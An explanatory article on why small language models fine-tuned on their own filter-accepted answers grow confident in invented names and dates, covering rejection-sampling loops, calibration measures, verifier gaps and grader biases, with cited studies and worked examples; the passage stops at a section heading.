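# Why small language models trained on their own accepted answers become confident about invented details

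## The training loop and the error it can produce

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on large collections of text and then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example answers. In self-training, developers sample these answers from the model itself, often discard some, and fine-tune the model on the rest. The method is cheap because it needs few or no human-written answers. But if nothing in the process checks facts, the model may learn to repeat its own mistakes and confidently state made-up names, dates and figures.

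Models make these mistakes before any self-training starts. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) had one model write questions from Wikipedia passages, then put the questions to 24 others without the passages. One question asked for the date of birth of Edmond Thorailler, a French notary and politician born on 17 June 1911. The whole reply was "1923." The only French model on their list is CroissantLLMChat, which has between one and three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). An English question about Lillian Richter, an American lithographer born in 1915, got a full sentence giving 1932. Each year is an invented specific, a precise but false detail that a model produces when it lacks the correct information. Rykov and colleagues removed refusals from their dataset, so these examples illustrate the error but don't show how often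 it occurs.

Large models make the error too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, gave a different wrong birthday for the same person in each of three attempts, although it was told to give a date only if it knew the answer.

### The four steps

The loop that could turn such an answer into training material runs as follows.

1. Sample. The model answers each question in a pool, usually several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
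2. Filter. A check of some kind scores the answers and keeps those that pass. These are the accepted outputs.
3. Fine-tune. Training adjusts the parameters so that each token of the accepted outputs becomes more probable.
4. Repeat. The adjusted model answers the questions again, and its answers go through the same filter.

The procedure is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning when the model samples several answers per question and a filter discards some of them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes most earlier self-improvement methods as versions of this loop. It also explains that the sampling needs randomness, because a model that always writes its most probable answer would give the filter identical samples. Its experiments used 128 answers per question. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, drew one answer to each of 3,000 trivia questions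 and, in their standard loop, trained on all of them without a filter.

The second step, the filter, determines what "accepted" means. If the filter is an answer key, it accepts only outputs that match the key. A key that lists 17 June 1911 rejects "1923", and if the model never produces the right date, the question adds nothing to the training data. Unit tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics work the same way, and all of these are called ground-truth verifiers. For obscure people and open-ended questions, however, often nobody has an answer key.

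The alternative is to have a model judge the answers. Song and colleagues tried several ways of having a model grade its own work. It can label an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", with the probability of "Correct" as the score. It can also write a justification and give a mark from 1 to 10, or compare answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. Acceptance then means only that the model rated the answer highly enough. If "1923." gets a mark of 8 and the threshold is 7, it becomes training data without being checked against any record of the man's birth.

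### Two origins in 2022

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an answer key to select the training data. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale (a short chain of reasoning) and an answer for each problem. They kept the rationales whose answers matched the key and fine-tuned GPT-J on them. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate the next set of rationales and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising, each time starting the fine-tuning from the original GPT-J.

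Under this scheme, the model learns nothing from problems it always fails. For those problems, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to it, and deleted the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the method reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. The answer key still checks only the final answer, so with five options per question, a rationale with bad reasoning can be accepted because it reaches the right option by chance.

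Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, selected training data without an answer key. Their model, PaLM, was large, with 540 billion parameters. They had it generate 32 chains of reasoning per question and kept every chain that ended in the most frequent answer. In one of their examples, about a restaurant bill, two of three chains reach $108 and the third omits the appetizer and reaches $96, so the two ending in $108 go into training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

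The majority answer is, in their words, "not necessarily a correct answer". They justify training on it with a measurement from the GSM8K training questions, where answers that made up a larger share of the samples were more often right, and wrong majority answers tended to have small shares. But they measured a very large model doing arithmetic, and it is far from obvious that the result carries over to a model of one or two billion parameters answering questions about a little-known notary. A vote would have rejected DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, since no date came up twice, but it would unanimously accept 1923 from a model that wrote that year every time, even if the year was invented. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes, so it suits sums and multiple-choice letters but not a paragraph of biography.

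### Three meanings of confidence

To say that a model becomes "confident" about an invented date can mean at least three things, and researchers measure them in different ways.

Token probability is the most common. Whenever the model writes a token, it has computed a probability for every token that it could have written there. In a multiple-choice test a researcher can read off the probability of the chosen letter. A written answer has several tokens, and their probabilities have to go into one number somehow. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use the geometric mean:

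p̄ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_T are their probabilities. This has a side effect for names. The real choice mostly falls on the first token, and once that is in place the remainder follows with probability close to 1. A four-token name whose first token had a probability of 0.5 therefore scores about 0.84, which looks a good deal more certain than the choice was.

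When a user asks a model how sure it is, the percentage it gives is generated text and need not match its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the two on the same items and finds stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on average, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The worst failures occurred when the model spread its probability over many possible first tokens but still stated high confidence.

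Another kind of confidence is assured wording, which is what a reader sees when the model answers "1923." without "perhaps" or "I think". Wording has no number attached, so researchers have to assign one. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a judge model to rate how decisive each assertion is, and maps hedging phrases to probabilities using surveys of how people understand them. It is doubtful whether hedges reflect what a model knows at all. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that confidence expressed in words or numbers may reflect a learned style of communication. The printed example in the Thorailler case gives only the wording, so it doesn't show how much probability the model had put on 1923.

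Most studies of self-training measure only one of these kinds of confidence. Sumit and colleagues read the probabilities of multiple-choice options. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also rely on token probabilities and a multiple-choice test. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, ask the model whether its answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct and measure the probability of "yes" relative to "no". They call this verbalized confidence, although the model never states a percentage. None of the three studies measured confidence in a freely written name or date. In the 2022 work on PaLM, "confidence" meant the share of samples that agree.

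The way researchers measure confidence can change the result. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model got about 91% of 99 trivia questions right, and the confidence it gave along with its answers was close to that figure. When the experimenters instead asked afterwards whether each answer was true, its average confidence fell to about 78%, which makes the same model look underconfident. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of stated and token confidence reached different conclusions, and shows that the measure that appears better can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

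### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and six are right, its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers of varying confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, often ten of them, each covering ten points of confidence, and computes

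ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is one group, |Bₘ| the number of answers in it, N the number of answers altogether, and acc and conf the group's accuracy and mean confidence. The ten answers above all fall into one group, and the ECE is 0.30. Add ten more at 50% confidence with five right, a group with no gap, and the ECE falls to 0.15. Because the formula takes absolute values, too little confidence counts just as much as too much.

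Confidence can help a user decide which answers to distrust only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and ECE does not measure it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

If all ten answers stand at exactly 90%, confidence cannot separate them and AUROC is 0.5. Now let the six right answers have 92% and the four wrong ones 87%. Mean confidence is still 90% and accuracy still 60%, so the model is as overconfident as before, but AUROC is 1, and anyone who discards answers below 90% keeps only the right ones. (The ECE rises to about 0.40, because the answers now fall into two groups. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cautions that ECE depends on the grouping,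 and reports it together with AUROC for the reason that either can be good while the other is poor.)

Real small models behave similarly, though less neatly. Sumit and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on 600 multiple-choice questions before any self-training. It got 57.3% right with a mean confidence of 96.3%, and its ECE was 0.391, nearly all from overconfidence. Its confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.711 and 86.7% accuracy on the fifth of the questions where it was most confident. But the differences in confidence were concentrated very close to 100%. On 283 of the 600 questions, the chosen option had a probability of at least 0.999999, so they had to keep the logarithms at full precision to avoid ties in the ranking.

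Temperature scaling can partly correct this kind of overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant of about 10.5, fitted on half of the questions, reduced ECE on the other half to 0.074. Rescaling doesn't change which answer the model chooses, and in general it can't fix a bad ranking of answers by confidence. So when self-training makes a model more confident, it matters a good deal whether confidence has only risen overall or the ranking has also worsened.

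Yeom and colleagues found the opposite combination in a model of the same name and size. They tested it on competition mathematics and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Before self-training, its ECE was only 0.101, but its AUROC was 0.408, which is worse than chance. The two studies used different tasks and different measures of confidence, and their figures do not show which difference explains the contrast. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* shows more clearly how much the measure alone can change a result. In that paper, Gemma-3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.497 by token probability and 0.783 by its own stated confidence.

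### What counts as small

"Small" in this literature means roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Song and colleagues start at the bottom of that range, Yeom and colleagues cover one to eight billion, and *Beyond Accuracy* uses one model of seven billion and one of eight. *The Alignment Paradox* covers seven to 14 billion. The upper limit is probably partly practical, since researchers can fine-tune models of this size repeatedly on modest hardware. The experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* ran on a single graphics processor.

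## Why a filter that cannot check facts lets invented details through

A filter changes how often each of the model's own answers appears in the training data, but it adds no knowledge. An answer becomes more common only if the filter accepts it more often than the alternatives. When the filter cannot distinguish the right birth year from a wrong one, both years pass at nearly the same rate, and training barely changes the balance between them. The same filter may still reject "I'm not sure" far more often than it rejects an answer with a year in it. The model then learns to give a year instead of expressing doubt, and the years it gives are wrong about as often as before.

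### The filter as a reweighting

Suppose that a model gives the answer y to some question with probability p(y), and that the filter accepts this answer with probability a(y). The share of y among the accepted outputs is then

p′(y) = p(y) × a(y) / ā

where ā is the acceptance rate over all answers, that is, the sum of p(y) × a(y). Song and colleagues use a more general version, with a weight in place of a(y). If the filter has a fixed threshold and always gives an answer the same score, the weight is simply 1 or 0. But a grader that writes out a justification can score the same answer differently on different occasions, so it makes more sense to treat acceptance as a probability.

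The formula predicts how the model will answer after training, assuming fine-tuning reproduces the accepted outputs faithfully. In practice, training may also sharpen the model, concentrating its probability on fewer answers than the filter alone would.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes ā:

p′(y) / p′(z) = [p(y) / p(z)] × [a(y) / a(z)]

Filtering multiplies the odds between two answers by the ratio of their acceptance rates. A strict filter that accepts every answer at a rate of 10% and a lax one that accepts every answer at a rate of 90% both leave these odds unchanged.

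In a hypothetical example, a model is asked what year somebody was born. Before training, it hedges 20% of the time, gives the right year 10% of the time and a wrong year 70% of the time. The grader accepts few hedges. It has no record of the birth, so it accepts right years only slightly more often than wrong ones.

| Answer | Share before training | Chance of acceptance | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
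|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 20% | 20% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Right year | 10% | 80% | 12.4% | 13.7% |
| Wrong year | 70% | 75% | 81.4% | 84.5% |

Out of 100 answers in the first round, the filter accepts on average 4 hedges, 8 right years and 52.5 wrong ones, for a total of 64.5. Dividing each count by 64.5 gives the new shares. Each round multiplies the odds of a wrong year against a hedge by 0.75/0.20, or 3.75, but multiplies the odds of the right year against a wrong one by only 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07.

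Accuracy rises from 10% to 13.7%, but the share of false statements also rises, from 70% to 84.5%, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see only the improvement. Among answers that name a year, the share that are right rises from 12.5% to 14.0%. If the acceptance rates never changed, hedges would fall below 0.5% in the third round, but the right year would not overtake the wrong ones until the 31st.

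This result assumes that the grader accepts specific answers more often than hedges. If it had accepted 75% of hedges as well, one round would have left the shares almost unchanged, at 19.9%, 10.6% and 69.5%. A grader with an answer key would have passed only the right year, and the model would have learned it in one round.

### Better than chance may not be enough

In theory, even a slight preference for right answers is enough to win in the end. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied reinforcement learning, a related form of training that makes rewarded answers more probable and unrewarded ones less so. They describe a checker by Youden's index,

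J = TPR − FPR

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If q is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, their analysis gives

dq/dt = −η × (J / σ) × q² × (1 − q)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the rewards. As long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. Below zero they take over, and at zero nothing moves. Rad and colleagues reproduced this turning point by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python with a checker to which they had added errors. A noisier checker slowed the learning down but, as long as J was positive, did not change its predicted destination.

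In the birth-year example, J is 0.05 when comparing right years with wrong ones, so the theory predicts eventual success. That prediction is little help for obscure facts, because thirty-one rounds is far more than anyone is likely to run. It also requires the model to give the right answer occasionally, because the equation predicts no change at q = 1. J can also vary between questions. A model that has settled on 1923 as Edmond Thorailler's birth year may well accept 1923 and reject 1911, making J negative on that question even if the same grader does reasonably well on average.

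Evidence from code shows that a filter that works on average can still accept errors on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers models from three families, trained with test suites that separated right from wrong programs overall but let some faulty ones through. As the theory predicts, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any family. It drifted down in one family but stayed flat in the other two instead of dying out. Nearly half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks.

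Calculating J requires knowing which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on noisy verifiers, notes that a growing number of methods, such as majority voting, don't use a trusted answer key. Developers who use these methods can't compute J from inside the loop, so they can't tell whether their filter is slowly helping or harming the model.

### The generation-verification gap

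Song and colleagues measure a filter's usefulness by the generation-verification gap, which is the model's accuracy after reweighting minus its accuracy before. They calculate it from the accepted outputs, before any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can raise a score for unrelated reasons. For instance, the accuracy of their 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models rose by more than the gap in the first round of training, and the extra gain came from learning the answer format the test required.

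For a single question on which a share c of the model's answers is right, the definition works out to

gap = c × (1 − c) × (TPR − FPR) / ā

so Youden's index decides the sign here as well. In the birth-year example the gap in the first round is 2.4 percentage points, but little of that comes from telling the years apart. Accuracy counts a hedge as a wrong answer, and if the filter had accepted hedges as readily as wrong years, the gap would have been only 0.6 points. A positive gap is therefore compatible with a rise in false statements. It also gives no sign of whether a model has stopped hedging.

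The measurements date from December 2024 and cover base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model answered each question 128 times and graded each answer once. The table gives the results for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In both cases the score was the probability the model gave the label "Correct", with a cut-off set separately for each question.

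| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy on facts | Gap on facts (points) | Accuracy on mathematics | Gap on mathematics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.06 | 26.2% | 3.39 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 48.8% | 5.27 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 76.4% | 4.66 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 81.7% | 2.38 |

With the same kind of filter, the same models gained two to five points on mathematics but less than one point on facts, even at 72 billion parameters. For the seven older Qwen-1.5 models, 13 of the 14 measurements on facts were negative, so the accepted answers were right slightly less often than the rest.

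Song and colleagues had expected this. A model can check a sum by working through it again, but it can check a date only if it has learned the date, and then it could probably have given the date in the first place. Their evidence is narrower for facts than for mathematics, because for facts they report only the "Correct" label, a method they found less stable than a written judgement.

More recent work suggests that the method of grading was not the main problem. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks and had each grader reason before giving a verdict. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain was higher for mathematics and logic puzzles than for tasks that rely on knowledge of the world or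 of a scientific field, and it was lowest when models graded their own answers. The questions were mostly exam-style, and a grader seems unlikely to do better with the birth year of a little-known notary.

### What happens over several rounds

On mathematics, the loop stops working after a few rounds. Song and colleagues ran it on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using written verdicts of correct or incorrect, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. When they used the probability of "Correct" with the 7-billion model, the gap fell that far in one round. The reweighting formula may explain this. Once training has removed the answers that the filter rejects, nearly all the remaining answers pass, whether right or wrong, and reweighting doesn't change the probabilities of answers that are accepted at the same rate.

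The answers also became less varied. The experimenters counted the questions for which at least one of k sampled answers was right. This number rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k, so the model was losing right answers that it had given only rarely. This loss did not occur when true labels replaced the model's own judgments, but it did when a 72-billion-parameter model graded the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, because on some questions the smaller model settled on a wrong answer that the grader accepted.

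That control indicates that the loss came from the filter's mistakes, since the rest of the loop was the same in both runs. The experiment used mathematics, where the filter had a real gap to begin with. On facts, the gap was close to zero from the start, so the loop has even less to offset its own errors.

### The claim that small models cannot improve themselves

Song and colleagues state that small models cannot improve themselves, and that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have a gap of zero or less on mathematics with nearly every filter. Their figures support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has a negative gap in six of eight filter settings. Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B each have a positive gap in seven of the eight, although several of these gaps are a fraction of a point.

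Their test of combined filters, which required an answer to pass two or three kinds of check at once, contradicts the claim more clearly. Every filter, single or combined, had a positive gap for both Qwen-2 0.5B (0.2 to 3.4 points) and Qwen-2 1.5B (1.3 to 7.7 points). The 7.7-point gap came from requiring both a high probability of "Correct" and a high written mark, and it was larger than any gap for the seven-billion or 72-billion model in the same test.

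The relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the remaining room for improvement, grew with model size. A gain of two points means more for a model that is already right 80% of the time than for one that is right 20% of the time. When answers were scored from 1 to 10, the relative gap on GSM8K rose from 1.6% for Qwen-2 0.5B to 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3% for the larger models in that family. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. The trend is rougher in Qwen-1.5, where the seven-billion model has a smaller relative gap than the four-billion one, and the absolute gap shows no such trend.

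These figures suggest that some small models from 2024 could improve their arithmetic slightly by filtering their answers, and that larger models removed a greater share of their remaining errors. Model size made no such difference on facts.

### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap between supplying facts and judging them. Since nobody knows how often a given real fact appeared in a model's training data, they made up 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They taught these to eight open models of three to 14 billion parameters, training them only on sentences that stated the facts, with ten different wordings of each. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to supply the answer ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and, separately,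 to judge a proposed one.

All eight models learned to recognise the right answer before they learned to produce it. For part of the training, they could recognise it well above chance but almost never produced it. Further training usually closed this gap, but not in Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. When the experimenters then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the models soon lost the ability to state the made-up facts but still recognised many of them.

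Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer, and trained the models again. The models switched to the new answer when asked to supply one. When asked to judge answers, they accepted the new one but also still accepted the old one, which none of the new sentences had called false.

Plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same omission, because it never teaches the model that the discarded answers were wrong. A model that learns to answer "1923" in a round of self-training may start to accept 1923 while still accepting 1911. The acceptance rates of the two answers would then move closer together, and the filter would separate them even less in the next round. This is an inference, because Davidson and colleagues tested deliberate updates and did not train any model on its own answers.

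### Exposure, and who proposes the answer

Davidson and colleagues attribute the earlier null result to the amount of exposure. With too little exposure to a fact, a model can neither state nor recognise it. With more, it can recognise the fact but not state it, and with plenty it can do both, so a gap between the two abilities appears only in the middle range. They saw the same order in commercial models, which they asked about stock index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The more press coverage a subject gets, the earlier the models became able to both state and recognise facts from a given year onwards. They never fully reached that point for lottery numbers. Davidson and colleagues think Natural Questions shows no gap because models have had enough exposure to its facts to develop both abilities.

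This cannot be the whole explanation for a small model. Qwen-2 0.5B answered only 6.5% of those questions correctly, so it probably had not learned the facts thoroughly. More likely, most of them had barely appeared in its training data, it had learned a few well, and only a small number fell in between. An average over such a mixture would also be near zero. Exposure could then still explain the result, but for a model this small the cause would mostly be too little exposure.

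The source of the candidate answer probably matters as much. Davidson and colleagues distinguish answers proposed by a user from answers proposed by the model, and they chose to study the first kind. The false statements in their controls paired a made-up cure with a real disease, so a model can reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria using what it has learned about malaria. In self-training, the wrong candidates are the model's own guesses, to which it already assigned the highest probability.

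Some evidence suggests that such candidates are harder to reject. Lu and colleagues compared pairs of different models and found that a grader accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions more closely resembled those of the model it was grading. This resemblance is greatest when a model grades itself.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half of the time. When shown a score to judge, it accepted 80% of the right ones and 12% of the false ones, which the experimenters had made by randomly shifting the points by up to ten. A filter with those rates on the model's own answers would raise accuracy from 50% to 87% in one round of reweighting. But a model's own mistakes may be much harder to reject than random alterations, and Davidson and colleagues did not test a filter on repeated samples.

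Even a filter that is good at recognizing the right answer can select it only if the model generates it. If a model gives the right year once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 128 answers will contain it only about 12% of the time. In the other batches, the filter can choose only between errors and hedges. A user who already has the right year in mind can avoid this problem by including it in the question, since the model then only has to confirm it.

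The two sets of results are compatible on this account, because a model may know enough to confirm a fact that someone else supplies and still gain nothing from sorting its own guesses. But neither study varied the exposure and the source of the candidates together, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

### Why small size weakens the filter

A small model stores fewer facts, so it more often has nothing to check an answer against. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates how many facts a model has stored, including those it cannot produce on request. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were missing fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The leading models had stored 95% to 98%. A large model that gets a date wrong has often stored the right one and failed to retrieve it, so a second look might help. When a one-billion-parameter model gets a date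 wrong, it usually hasn't stored the right one, so it can judge little more than whether its answer is plausible.

Checking an answer takes skill as well as knowledge. Song and colleagues tested this with four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where a grader needs only the rules to verify a solution. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering added 17 points. For the three smaller Qwen-2 models, filtering changed the score by no more than 0.1 points.

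*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar limit in newer models. Gemma 3 1B failed to improve by revising its own solutions to reasoning puzzles. Small models rejected too many correct solutions when grading, and often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when revising. A four-billion-parameter model got better at easy puzzles, but without true labels it did not progress to hard ones. The paper also notes that other researchers have reported gains at 1.5 and three billion parameters, so there is no fixed size below which the loop fails. Whether it works seems to depend on the task and the model family.

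Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested commercial models on facts. The largest Gemini 3 model rejected 83% of false statements, the middle one 75% and the smallest 56%, while their acceptance of true statements changed much less. Google made the two smaller models by distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger one, so the comparison does not isolate size. None of the commercial models ever declined to judge a statement, though some often declined to state a fact themselves. In a printed response about lottery numbers from August 2002, the model wrote that it had no access to a database of past draws. It still concluded that the numbers were not incorrect, reasoning that statements in such prompts often match the data they come from. A filter that works this way approves statements it lacks the knowledge to check.

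A large model is not necessarily reliable at grading its own answers. Lu and colleagues found that false positive rates often rose with model size, and that strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-grading. They suspect that these models have already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A larger model can still be useful for grading a smaller one's answers, and this arrangement widened the gap in tests by Song and colleagues.

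## What the filter rewards in place of truth

Developers without an answer key mostly filter answers by a grade from a model, a vote among samples from the model being trained, or that model's confidence in what it wrote. All three favor correct answers some of the time, and often in mathematics, but they let through different errors.

### A grader that favours its own side of the conversation

Chat models read a conversation as alternating turns by a user and an assistant, and the assistant's turns normally hold what the model wrote. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer changes with whose turn the answer appears in. They used six open models (a smaller and a larger one from each of three families) and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.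 For every question, they placed each of the four options once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to "true", by a percentage it stated, and by its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

Confidence was higher in the assistant's turn in all 18 comparisons. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

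| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. The smaller model in each family shows more of it when measured by the probability of "true", but the other two measures show no such pattern. The bias also appeared on grade-school mathematics, on questions built around common misconceptions, and on MMLU questions without the answer options. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, also showed it, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

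Here, the model's "own" answer means one that the experimenters put in its turn. The model had not chosen most of these answers, since three of every four were wrong options. Answers that the model sampled itself might produce a larger or smaller bias. The printed prompts also use "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may account for part of the difference.

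The bias was most visible on some of the wrong options, which models rated close to 0% in the user's turn and as high as 60% in their own. A filter with a threshold of 50% would reject such an answer in the user's turn but could accept it in the model's. Right answers that already have high confidence have less room to rise, so the filter separates right from wrong less well. A bias that added the same amount to every answer would also let more answers past a fixed threshold, but it would not change their order.

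Developers can remove much of the bias by pasting the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for a grade. Averaged over the six models, this reduced ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for the probability of "true" and from 0.501 to 0.240 for the phrases. It does not correct the poorer calibration caused by instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read confidence directly from the probabilities of the four options, the base models had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.10 and the chat models 0.11 to 0.42. ECE rose more for the smaller model in every family. For example, it rose from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.103 to 0.245 for Gemma 3 27B.

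Ownership bias, the tendency of a grader to favour text in the assistant's turn, does not explain the near-zero gaps that Song and colleagues measured on facts, because their graders were base models and had no assistant's turn. A small chat model used as the grader probably has this bias in addition to the lack of knowledge that they found.

### Assured and detailed answers

Graders also respond to how an answer reads. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on models as judges and cites Lee and colleagues (2025) for the finding that judges mark down expressions of uncertainty. In the earlier experiments, appeals to authority also raised scores, even when the prompt warned against them. The paper adds a case in which the judge could gather its own evidence. Two copies of a judge confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows. One gave the work a score of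 0.99. The other, which had also received a false note from a supposed expert, gave it 0.70 and failed it.

Longer, more detailed answers are also more likely to be accepted. According to the review in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), model judges favour longer answers even when these are less accurate, and fake references and rich formatting sway both model and human judges. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, also favour longer ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that judges sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics, where they could in principle check the steps.

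The best-known result on expressed confidence comes from Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024). In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, they gave reward models the same answer with either a high or a low confidence score attached. Every reward model they tested tended to favour the high-confidence version, some much more than others.

An invented date or citation makes an answer both longer and more authoritative, so these preferences suggest that graders will accept it more often than a hedge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding verbosity and confidence shifts a model towards detailed fabrications, but does not measure this effect. The experiments on judges support the claim that they reward verbosity and confidence, but do not establish how strong the preference is when a small model grades short answers about obscure people. The strength of that preference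 would determine how fast hedges disappear.

### Why guessing pays

Even a grader with no taste for assurance can reward guessing, because of the way it counts points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the argument about benchmarks. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

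p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and abstention scores 0. A guess can therefore never do worse than an admission of ignorance, and it does better whenever p is above zero. The paper's survey of influential benchmarks found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

Its proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays only if

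p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty for an error is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. In the earlier birth-year example, 12.5% of the years the model named were right. Naming a year gains 0.125 points on average under the usual scoring but loses 0.75 points at the 50% threshold, so the model would do better to abstain.

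A self-training filter works much like the usual scoring. It drops rejected hedges and rejected wrong years from the training data without penalizing the model for either. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can't subtract points because it trains only on the answers it keeps. Reinforcement learning can, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that most successful uses of it for reasoning still score answers only as right or wrong, and that this often worsens calibration.

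The penalty also requires someone to know which answers are wrong. Suppose that developers give one point for every answer the grader accepts and subtract one for every answer it rejects, and that the grader accepts 80% of right years and 75% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example. A right year then earns 0.60 points on average and a wrong year 0.50, while abstention earns nothing, so the model should still name a year, whatever it knows. If the developers raise the penalty to four points, a wrong year loses 0.25 points on average and a right one earns zero, so the model gains nothing by naming a year, however sure it is. Only a penalty between three and four points makes the choice depend on how likely the year is to be right. At 3.5 points, for example, naming a year raises the average score if the year has more than about a 56% chance of being right. The range is narrow because the grader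 accepts right and wrong years at similar rates. To find it, the developers would have to measure those rates, which requires an answer key.

### How a vote can train a model towards an error

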